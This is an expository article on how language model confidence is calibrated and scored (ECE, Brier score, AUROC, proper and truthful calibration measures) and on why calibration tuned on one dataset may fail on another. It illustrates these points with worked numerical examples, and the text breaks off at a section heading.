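# Does calibrated confidence transfer across datasets? Benchmark fitting and Goodhart's law in language model calibration

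## What does it mean for a model's confidence to be calibrated, and how is it scored?

A language model can give each of its answers a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of answers with confidence 0.8 are right. An operator can use these confidences to withhold doubtful answers, or to send hard questions to a stronger model or a person. Models are often overconfident, and researchers have proposed many ways to correct this. They typically tune the confidence on one question-answering dataset and report a low calibration error on other questions from the same dataset. The improvement may not carry over to a different dataset, and judging whether it does requires care about what the error measures.

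### Calibration and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote down the definition that much of the work on language models has since adopted. Let $C$ be the confidence in an answer and let $Z$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(Z = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

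The probability here is taken over a distribution of questions and the model's answers to them. Calibration is therefore a property of a confidence method and a population of questions together, and a claim that a model is "calibrated" is incomplete unless it names the questions. The same model can be calibrated on trivia and badly overconfident on chemistry. Every published figure is also an estimate because, as Guo and colleagues point out, confidence is continuous and the probability cannot be computed exactly from a finite sample. They add that perfect calibration cannot be achieved in practice.

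Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of its absolute level. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. It gets 45 of the first group and 20 of the second group correct.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
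| 0.6 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| All | 100 | 65 | 0.65 | |

This model is poorly calibrated because it is overconfident in both groups. Its confidence is still somewhat informative, since the answers at 0.9 are right more often than the answers at 0.6. By contrast, a model that gave all 100 answers a confidence of 0.65 would be calibrated on these questions, but its confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The terms for these two properties vary. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on confidence before and after a model reasons, uses "absolute calibration" for calibration and "failure prediction" for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

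### Where the number comes from

A language model writes text in short pieces, or tokens, and computes a probability for each, so the simplest measure of its confidence in an answer is the probability of the answer's tokens. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found these probabilities well calibrated in large models on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where each answer is a single token.

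For open-ended questions, the same researchers had the model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true or false. They used the probability the model gave to "true", which they named P(True), as its confidence.

Verbalised confidence is the confidence a model states in its response, such as "85%". Measuring it requires only one response and no access to the model's internals. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled three open models and found that fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5. Confidence in wrong answers also clustered at high values.

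Another approach is to sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and use the share that agree as the confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, estimate that this takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer.

A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text, to predict whether the model's answer is correct. Training a probe requires questions with known answers, so every probe is initially fitted to the dataset those questions came from.

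Ghosh and colleagues found evidence against treating these five as measures of one underlying quantity, at least in small models. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on factual and mathematical questions, and asked for verbalised confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, where a correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. They decided before the experiment that a rank correlation of at least 0.60 would indicate a stable quantity, but the three correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed in about a quarter of those cases when points were at stake. Larger models may well be more consistent, but anyone who reports that a model is calibrated still has to specify how they obtained the confidence as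 well as which questions they used.

### Three scores for the same 100 answers

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To estimate it, researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, $B_1$ to $B_M$, and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct answers in a bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the mean confidence there. The 100 answers fall into two bins, and the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.13$. Confidence misses accuracy by 13 percentage points on average. Guo and colleagues also describe a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, while both points of this model would lie below it.

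Binning is a weakness of ECE because, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes, the result depends on the number of bins. With the same model, probe and 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues got an ECE of 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with ten. Practice also differs on whether bins should have equal width, as in Guo and colleagues, or hold equal numbers of answers, as in Kadavath and colleagues. More data does not always help, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) give the example of two saved versions of a model, one with 50% accuracy and one with 70%. A constant confidence of 0.6 has an ECE of zero on their pooled answers but 0.1 on each version separately. They therefore compute the error for each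 version and average the results. They also use a smoothed form of ECE without fixed bins.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2,$$

and lower is better. In the example, each of the 45 correct answers at 0.9 contributes $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and each of the 15 wrong ones contributes $0.9^2 = 0.81$. At 0.6 the contributions are 0.16 for each of the 20 correct answers and 0.36 for each of the 20 wrong ones. The total is 23, so the Brier score is 0.23. More than half of that total comes from the 15 confident mistakes. For comparison, a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25 on any set of questions.

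The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, define as a score whose expected value is lowest when the confidence equals the true probability. A line of algebra shows why it qualifies. If an answer is correct with probability $p$ and the stated confidence is $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right does not involve $q$, and the second vanishes only at $q = p$, so the expected score is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. In the group with 75% accuracy, a confidence of 0.9 gives an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.1875 for a confidence of 0.75. The absolute difference $|q - z|$ lacks this property. A forecaster who knows that the probability is 0.75 gets an expected score of 0.375 by stating 0.75, but a better score of 0.25 by claiming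 certainty. The logarithmic score, which is $-\ln q$ for a correct answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, is also proper, but it has no upper limit, so a single wrong answer at confidence 1 makes the average infinite.

Discrimination has its own score, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Wang, Hofweber and colleagues describe it in terms of pairs. Take every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and count the share in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with half credit for ties:

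$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^{+} > C^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C^{+} = C^{-}),$$

where $C^{+}$ is the confidence of a random correct answer and $C^{-}$ that of a random incorrect one. The example has 65 correct and 35 incorrect answers, which makes 2,275 pairs. In $45 \times 20 = 900$ of them the correct answer has 0.9 and the incorrect one 0.6. Another $45 \times 15 + 20 \times 20 = 1{,}075$ pairs are ties. The AUROC is $(900 + 537.5)/2{,}275$, or about 0.63, against 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. Ties make up nearly half of the pairs because the model uses only two confidence values, and a model that writes "95%" after almost everything has the same handicap in a worse form.

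AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the model had written 0.2 in place of 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.6, its AUROC would still be 0.63, while its ECE would have risen to 0.49.

### What the Brier score is made of

Since the Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination, a single value leaves open which of the two is at fault. In 1973 Allan Murphy published a decomposition for weather forecasts that separates them. Group the answers by confidence, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ answers, confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and let $a$ be the overall accuracy. Then

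$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Despite its name, reliability is an error term, so lower is better. It is the squared counterpart of ECE, and in the example it equals $0.6 \times 0.15^2 + 0.4 \times 0.10^2 = 0.0175$. A researcher can remove it without changing the model through recalibration, which means fitting a map from raw scores to probabilities on labelled examples. Here, replacing 0.9 with 0.75 and 0.6 with 0.5 reduces reliability to zero and the Brier score from 0.23 to 0.2125, while leaving the AUROC unchanged.

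Resolution measures how far the accuracies of the groups spread around the overall accuracy of 0.65. It has a minus sign because higher resolution is better. Here it is $0.6 \times 0.10^2 + 0.4 \times 0.15^2 = 0.015$, far below the maximum of 0.2275 for this accuracy, which a model would reach if its confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones.

That maximum is the uncertainty term, $0.65 \times 0.35 = 0.2275$. It depends only on how often the model is right, and it equals the Brier score of a constant confidence of 0.65. This makes Brier scores hard to compare across datasets of different difficulty. If a model is right 95% of the time, the uncertainty term is only 0.0475, and the model can get that score by reporting 95% confidence on every answer, which does nothing to separate right answers from wrong ones.

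*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) counts a forecast as useful if its Brier score is below its uncertainty term, which happens when resolution exceeds reliability. The 100 answers narrowly fail this test, since their Brier score is 0.23 and their uncertainty is 0.2275, with a resolution of 0.015 and a reliability of 0.0175. These confidences therefore score slightly worse than using the overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer, though they do contain information that recalibration can recover.

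Resolution and AUROC overlap, but they measure different things. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution does not depend on whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy, so a classifier that is always exactly wrong has the maximum resolution. If the confidence values in the example are swapped, so that the more accurate group of 60 answers has confidence 0.6 and the less accurate group of 40 has 0.9, resolution remains 0.015, but AUROC falls to 0.37 and reliability rises to 0.0775. The Brier score gets worse because it includes the reliability term.

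*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that Murphy's three-part split of squared error extends to any strictly proper score, meaning one that only the true probability optimises.

On real data, the parts can rank methods in opposite orders. Ghosh and colleagues compared three kinds of confidence on the 842 questions that had all three. Their probe is unusual because they trained it to predict whether sampled answers would disagree, rather than whether the answer was correct.

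| Source of confidence | ECE (10 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised | 0.033 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.068 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Verbalised confidence has the best ECE of the three signals, and agreement between samples has clearly the worst. The Brier score reverses this order because agreement has twice the resolution, and its extra reliability error is small by comparison. The verbalised scores stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%, which is enough for a low ECE even though they are the least informative of the three signals.

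### When the score becomes the target

All of these scores are stand-ins for what a model's users want, which is confidence that tracks when the model is right on whatever questions they ask. Researchers can compute only a score on a particular set of questions with known answers. Goodhart's law concerns what happens when people optimise such a stand-in. In Marilyn Strathern's popular wording from 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts that central banks had picked monetary measures with a stable relationship to inflation and made them targets, and that in most cases the relationship then broke down.

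Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which the link between a proxy and a goal can fail under optimisation:

- Regressional: picking the cases with the best proxy values also picks the ones with the luckiest noise.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: someone intervenes on the proxy, or on what connects it to the goal, and the intervention itself breaks the link.
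- Adversarial: other agents, with goals of their own, exploit the proxy.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional form of Goodhart's law unavoidable wherever the measure is inexact, and any calibration score from a finite set of questions is inexact. They relate the extremal form to out-of-sample prediction in machine learning, so it is the closest of the four forms to a change of dataset. The match is loose because the new questions usually come from the user rather than from optimisation.

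In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount.

A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate confidence that scoring by absolute difference creates, because no reported confidence has a better expected score than the true probability. But that expectation is over the distribution that supplied the questions, and a confidence can be optimal there for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. A low calibration error on a fixed benchmark therefore leaves open whether the model can distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones, and whether the error would stay low on another dataset.

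## Can a low calibration error be reached without knowing which answers are right?

A low calibration error can be reached by giving every answer the same confidence. In the example of 100 answers, 65 of them correct, a confidence of 0.65 for each brings the ECE to zero. Choosing this number requires knowing how many answers are right but not which ones, and a labelled sample from the same dataset gives a good enough estimate. The share of answers a model gets right on a dataset is its base rate, and using it as the confidence for every answer is the standard counterexample to treating a low ECE as evidence of self-knowledge.

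| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.2300 | 0.0175 | 0.2125 |
| Recalibrated (0.75 and 0.5) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.2125 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| Constant (0.65) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2275 | 0 | 0.2275 |

ECE does not distinguish the constant from the recalibrated confidences, and AUROC does not distinguish the recalibrated confidences from the original ones. The Brier score differs in all three rows, but it is slightly better for the uninformative constant than for the original confidences. If training lowers a model's ECE without raising its AUROC, the model may have learned little more than the constant.

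The last two columns split the Brier score into calibration and refinement, as in *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022). Foster and Hart describe forecasting as sorting cases into bins and labelling each bin with a number. Calibration is Murphy's reliability term, and refinement is the average variance of outcomes within each bin, which equals uncertainty minus resolution. Suppose it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. A forecaster who says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days has a Brier score of 0, and one who says 50% every day has a score of 0.25, though both are calibrated in the long run. A third who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days sorts the days perfectly but labels them wrongly, and scores 0.0625. Recalibration corrects wrong labels but not bad sorting. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

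### Calibration on any sequence

Giving every answer the same confidence keeps calibration error low only while the base rate stays the same. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves a much stronger result for a game in which an opponent picks a sequence of events, such as rain or no rain, and a forecaster with no knowledge of meteorology announces probabilities. If the forecaster may randomise, there is a strategy that brings the announced probabilities arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies on every sequence the opponent could choose. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), several journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and it was published seven years after the first technical report.

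The forecaster has to randomise because an opponent who can predict the forecast can make it dry whenever the forecast is above 0.5 and rainy otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 0.5. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, explain that randomising blocks this strategy because the opponent may know how likely the forecaster is to pick each number but has to choose the weather before seeing which one is picked.

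Hart's short proof turns the game around. Let the forecaster choose from $N$ evenly spaced probabilities over $T$ days, and suppose for the moment that the opponent's strategy is known. The strategy may itself be random, but it implies a definite chance of rain each day, given what has happened so far. The forecaster works out that chance and announces the nearest of the $N$ values. Rounding adds an error of at most $1/(2N)$. The weather will also deviate from its own probabilities by luck, and Hart shows that this adds at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{N/T}$ on average, so that

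$$\mathbb{E}[\text{calibration error}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{2N} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{N}{T}}.$$

With $T = N^3$ days the two terms are equal and add up to $1/N$.

So far the forecaster has needed to know the opponent's strategy. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem removes that requirement. In a finite game where both sides may randomise, if a player can guarantee some result against each strategy of the opponent when it is known in advance, the player also has a single mixed strategy that guarantees it against all of them. The forecaster therefore has one strategy with an expected error of at most $1/N$ whatever the weather. A thousand days are enough for an expected error of 0.1, and 8,000 for 0.05. The proof shows only that the strategy exists, but later work gave explicit procedures, some very simple.

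For a language model, "rain" corresponds to "the answer is correct". A program that never sees the questions or the answers, and learns only whether each earlier answer was right, could assign calibrated confidences to the answers in the long run. This would hold even if the questions switched from trivia to chemistry halfway through, although only over the sequence as a whole. It would not be the kind of transfer discussed here, because the program would still learn whether each answer was right after the switch. Most benchmarks give no such feedback, so the theorem does not provide a practical way to game them, and on a fixed set of questions a constant confidence is simpler. The theorem matters because it implies that even a long record of good calibration, on events with no stable base rate, does not show that the forecaster knew anything about them.

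A forecaster can pass many stricter calibration tests without knowing the true probabilities. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) reviews attempts to strengthen the test, such as checking calibration separately on subsets like the even-numbered days. Suppose the weather repeats two dry days and then two rainy ones. A constant 0.5 forecast matches the frequency of rain overall, on odd days and on even days, but it misses that rain always follows two dry days in a row. Checking the days that follow two dry days would expose this error. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that, for any countable list of such checks, some forecasting scheme eventually satisfies them all on every sequence. Sandroni extended this finding to any test that produces a result in finite time and usually passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows only the test can pass it just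 as reliably.

The review also describes ways to detect an ignorant forecaster. Fortnow and Vohra constructed a quick test that such a forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, which is believed to be infeasible. Comparing forecasters is easier than certifying one in isolation. Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison can identify which.

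### When the true probabilities score worse

The constant forecast can even score better on ECE than a forecaster who reports the exact probability of each outcome. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, call a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster who knows these probabilities does best, at least approximately, by reporting them. They found that existing calibration measures were far from truthful.

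For ECE the reason is a single inequality. With $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$ and $z_i$ for the outcome,

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\Bigl|\sum_{i \in B_m}(c_i - z_i)\Bigr| \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\Bigl|\sum_{i}(c_i - z_i)\Bigr|.$$

The right-hand side is the ECE that results from replacing every confidence with the average confidence. Averaging therefore never raises ECE, whichever answers are right, and it lowers ECE when some groups are overconfident and others underconfident. In the 100-answer example, giving every answer the average confidence of 0.78 leaves the ECE at 0.13, while AUROC drops from 0.63 to 0.5.

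Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show how much ECE can reward a forecaster for not reporting the true probabilities. Suppose these probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and ECE is computed without bins, by comparing each distinct forecast with the frequency observed for it. An honest forecaster almost never gives the same number twice, so each observed frequency comes from a single case and is either 0 or 1. This is at least 1/3 away from the forecast, so the ECE is at least 1/3 however many cases there are. The ECE of a forecaster who always says 0.5 shrinks towards zero as cases accumulate. Even a forecaster who always says slightly more than 0.5, and is therefore miscalibrated, scores better than the honest one. Binning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because each bin has its own sampling error and the constant forecaster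 uses only one bin.

Replacing every forecast with the average forecast also never raises the smooth calibration error, which uses no bins. This measure gives each forecast a weight between −1 and 1 that may change only gradually with the forecast, and takes the largest weighted sum of errors that any such weighting produces. One option is to give every forecast the same weight, which already produces the full error of a forecaster who always gives the average. The error of the original forecasts is therefore at least as large. Hartline and colleagues prove the same for several related measures. Smoothing also doesn't make it harder to reach a low error without knowing which answers are right. Foster and Hart show in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* that a forecaster can guarantee smooth calibration without randomising.

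When outcomes arrive one at a time, a forecaster can also lower her calibration error by lying selectively. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example in which events come in threes: a fair coin flip, then a certain 0, then a certain 1. The honest forecasts are 0.5, 0 and 1. Over many rounds the coin will not land on each side exactly half the time, so the honest forecaster has a small calibration error. A strategic forecaster can remove this error by balancing each coin flip with an event that has the opposite outcome. If the coin comes up 1, she announces 0.5 for the second event, which she knows will be 0. If it comes up 0, she is honest about the second event and announces 0.5 for the third, which she knows will be 1. The events she gives a 0.5 chance now happen exactly half the time, so her calibration error is zero. Concealing what she knows for certain worsens her Brier score, which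 doubles from 0.083 to 0.167.

### What the newer measures guarantee

The Brier score is truthful, but it does not isolate calibration. A forecaster who honestly gives each fair coin flip a 50% chance of heads always scores 0.25, although her calibration is perfect. Researchers therefore wanted a calibration measure that approaches zero for calibrated forecasts, stays above zero for miscalibrated ones, and gives forecasters no incentive to misreport their beliefs.

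Haghtalab and colleagues proposed the subsampled smooth calibration error in 2024. It includes or leaves out each event at random, computes the smooth calibration error on the events that remain, and averages over all possible selections. The strategic forecaster in the coin example no longer knows which of her past errors will count, so she cannot reliably cancel them. Honesty is only approximately optimal under this measure, with a penalty at most a constant multiple of the lowest that any strategy could achieve. A forecaster can also still get a low penalty without knowing which answers are right, because the same paper gives a strategy whose penalty per forecast shrinks to zero on any sequence. Haghtalab and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes the ideal attainable.

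Hartline and colleagues removed the constant factor for a fixed batch of questions, which is the usual situation with a benchmark. Their averaged two-bin calibration error, or ATB, splits the confidence scale at a random point $q$ and squares the total error on each side:

$$\text{ATB} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{1}{N^2}\left(\Bigl(\sum_{c_i < q}(c_i - z_i)\Bigr)^2 + \Bigl(\sum_{c_i \ge q}(c_i - z_i)\Bigr)^2\right)\right].$$

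The expected ATB is the ATB formula with the true probabilities in place of the outcomes, plus a variance term that doesn't depend on the forecast. Forecasting the true probabilities makes the first term zero, so no other forecast has a lower expected ATB.

A constant confidence equal to the average of the true probabilities also makes ATB zero, because the errors on either side of $q$ cancel. In the 100-answer example, ATB is about 0.015 for the original confidences and exactly zero for both the recalibrated ones and the constant. Hartline and colleagues show that reporting the true probabilities is strictly best when the questions are a random sample, so ATB doesn't reward hiding information in that case. But the advantage over reporting the base rate is small. It equals the variance of the true probabilities divided by the number of questions, or 0.00015 for 100 questions if the true probabilities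 are 0.75 and 0.5.

When a model reports confidence in its own answers, it can also affect its score through its choice of answer. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) study classifiers that choose among several labels and are scored on their confidence in the chosen one. They found that a measure that is truthful for yes-or-no events is not truthful in this setting. An answer with probability $q$ of being right adds a variance of $q(1-q)$ to the expected error, which is 0.24 for an answer that is 60% likely to be right but only 0.09 for one that is 10% likely. Choosing a worse answer can therefore improve the score. Reinforcement learning rewards can have the same flaw when they favor deliberately wrong answers. Lu and colleagues propose adding a small penalty for each wrong answer, which changes the term to $1-q^2$ and makes the most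 likely answer the best choice.

They also prove that under a truthful measure a more informative calibrated predictor never has a higher expected error than a less informative one. The two can still tie, however, and under ATB a predictor that always gives the average true probability comes close to a tie.

### What bins can hide

The choice of bins can also produce a low ECE. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.69 and gets 25 right, and gives another 50 a confidence of 0.61 and gets 40 right. It is more confident where it is less accurate, and its AUROC is 0.34, well below chance. With ten equal-width bins, all 100 answers fall between 0.6 and 0.7, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.65, so the ECE is zero. With the two groups in separate bins, it would be 0.19. The Brier score is 0.241, worse than the 0.2275 from giving every answer a confidence of 0.65.

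This can happen unintentionally. Lu and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues (2019), who found that methods believed to produce well-calibrated predictions looked less calibrated when tested with more bins. But finer bins have the opposite fault, because they penalise forecasters for using many different values. Lu and colleagues also trained one small image classifier on different subsets of CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures in 100 categories, and recalibrated each saved version. When they compared the usual binned error with each version's predictive quality, the trend reversed between five bins and 2,000. A researcher choosing between these versions by ECE could justify opposite choices by changing the number of bins, while the truthful errors kept roughly the same order. This evidence comes from images, and calibrated versions of a single architecture are a favourable case for the theory,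 but the arithmetic of binning is not specific to images.

### Proper scores and the loss to users

The usual reply is that nobody should rely on ECE alone. Among calibrated confidences, a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score favours those that better separate right answers from wrong ones. Reporting it alongside ECE would show that the constant 0.65 is less informative than the recalibrated model, and would also reveal the strategic forecaster's weakness.

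A related defence is that calibration is useful in itself to people who act on the confidence values. Suppose a user can accept or pass on each of the 100 answers. Accepting a correct answer earns one point, accepting a wrong one loses two or four points depending on the stakes, and passing earns nothing. A user who takes the confidence at face value should accept answers with confidence above 2/3 when an error loses two points, and above 0.8 when it loses four.

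| Confidence | Points when an error costs 2 | Points when an error costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 and 0.6) | 15 | −15 |
| Recalibrated (0.75 and 0.5) | 15 | 0 |
| Constant (0.65) | 0 | 0 |

At the higher stakes, the original's overconfidence leads the user to accept 60 answers that are not worth accepting, and recalibration prevents that loss. Hu and Wu base a measure on this kind of comparison, the Calibration Decision Loss (CDL). For any decision problem, they compute how much better a user who trusts the confidences would have done if each confidence had been replaced with the observed accuracy at that confidence. CDL is the largest such improvement over all problems with payoffs between 0 and 1.

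It is at least the square of the ECE (computed without pooling different confidences) and at most twice the ECE. For the original confidences, that puts it between 0.017 and 0.26. The four-point bet alone accounts for a loss of 0.15 points a question, or 0.03 when the payoffs are rescaled to between 0 and 1. A low ECE therefore limits the loss for every user, but a high ECE may overstate the harm. Hu and Wu give the example of someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%. If the forecasts are 40% and 60% but the true frequencies are 20% and 80%, the ECE is 0.2 and the person still makes the right choice every time.

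The two-point bet shows the limit of the guarantee. A user who relies on the constant, which has an ECE and a CDL of zero, earns nothing, while a user who relies on the miscalibrated original earns 15 points. CDL bounds what users lose by trusting the numbers they were given, but it doesn't include what they lose because the numbers are uninformative. Hu and Wu's own algorithm drives the expected CDL towards zero on any sequence, without information about what comes next.

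Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that calibration under the Brier score carries over to every bounded proper scoring rule, and that this is equivalent to no user regretting that they trusted the forecasts, whatever bounded payoffs they face. Refinement does not carry over in the same way. They construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which does at least as well as the other on the Brier score, but their order reverses under another proper rule. Which of two informative methods is more useful can therefore depend on how people use the confidence, and a single proper score cannot determine which is more useful for everyone.

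The reply is nevertheless right about the constant. Its weakness is that a proper score, like ECE, is an average over the questions in one dataset. Let $x$ be whatever a confidence method uses, such as the wording of the question or the model's activations, and let $p_D(x)$ be the share of answers with that $x$ that are correct on dataset $D$. The expected Brier score of a confidence $q(x)$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[(q(x) - p_D(x))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_D\bigl[p_D(x)(1 - p_D(x))\bigr].$$

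The best possible report is $p_D(x)$, which depends on the dataset $D$. Anything that correlates with correctness on $D$ improves the score there, even if it has little to do with how the model reached its answer. Foster and Vohra make the related point in their review that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot validate one against an unknown distribution, because nobody knows the best attainable score in advance. A Brier score of 0.2125 could be the best that any method can do on those 100 questions, or far from it.

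Suppose the 60 answers in the more accurate group were about geography and the other 40 about chemistry. A rule that assigns confidence by topic alone, 0.75 for geography and 0.5 for chemistry, gives every answer the same confidence as the recalibrated model does. Any score computed from these confidences and outcomes is therefore the same for both, including the ECE of 0, the AUROC of 0.63 and the Brier score of 0.2125. If the model answers 40% of a harder set of geography questions correctly, the rule still assigns 0.75 to every answer. Its ECE is then 0.35, its AUROC is 0.5, and its Brier score is 0.3625, compared with 0.24 for a constant confidence of 0.4, the new base rate.

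## Why can a confidence score calibrated on one dataset be wrong on another?

The rule that set confidence by topic failed on harder geography questions because its value of 0.75 came from easier ones. Any method that uses labelled answers to set confidence can fail in the same way. The source dataset is the one researchers use to tune confidence, and the target dataset is a different one they then use to test it. An improvement in calibration transfers if it persists on the target dataset without retuning.

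### What has to stay the same

Let $S$ be a raw score, such as the number a model writes after its answer, and let $g$ be the map from scores to probabilities that recalibration fits. With enough labelled answers from a source dataset $A$, the map gives the share of correct answers at each score, $g(s) = P_A(Z = 1 \mid S = s)$. On a target dataset $B$, the mean squared gap between the map's output and the actual accuracy at each score is

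$$\mathbb{E}_B\Bigl[\bigl(P_A(Z=1 \mid S) - P_B(Z=1 \mid S)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

which is zero exactly when

$$P_B(Z = 1 \mid S = s) = P_A(Z = 1 \mid S = s) \quad \text{for every score } s \text{ that occurs on } B.$$

The map therefore transfers if an answer with a given score is equally likely to be right on both datasets. Confidence can sometimes stay calibrated even when this condition fails, because the map may turn several scores into the same confidence. That confidence may be too high for some scores and too low for others, and the errors may cancel.

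Bayes' rule shows what can break the condition. Write it in odds, where a probability $p$ has odds $p/(1-p)$:

$$\frac{P(Z=1 \mid s)}{P(Z=0 \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid Z=1)}{P(s \mid Z=0)} \times \frac{P(Z=1)}{P(Z=0)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the score's frequency among correct answers divided by its frequency among incorrect ones. The second is the odds that an answer is correct before we see its score, which depend only on overall accuracy. A harder dataset lowers the second factor, so the map stays correct only if the first rises just enough to keep their product the same.

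### A new mix of questions, and harder questions

The recalibrated model in the 100-answer example gave 60 answers a confidence of 0.75 and 40 a confidence of 0.5. A target dataset might have the same kinds of question in different proportions, so that only 20% of answers get 0.75 and 80% get 0.5. Accuracy at each confidence level stays the same, so the ECE stays at zero even though overall accuracy falls from 0.65 to 0.55. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome does not.

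On a harder target dataset, the model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.75 and the other half 0.5, but only 45% of the first half and 20% of the second are correct. Both scores are now 0.30 too high.

| Dataset | Overall accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE of a constant 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.65 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| New mix | 0.55 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Harder questions | 0.325 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.325 |

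The recalibrated confidences and the constant confidence had the same ECE on the source dataset, but only the recalibrated ones stay calibrated on the new mix of questions, because they vary with the kind of question the model is answering. On the harder questions, they do little better than the constant.

AUROC does not track calibration in either case. It falls on the new mix even though calibration holds, and it rises slightly on the harder questions even though calibration fails. The harder questions lower accuracy without making confidence worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

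### Averages over several datasets

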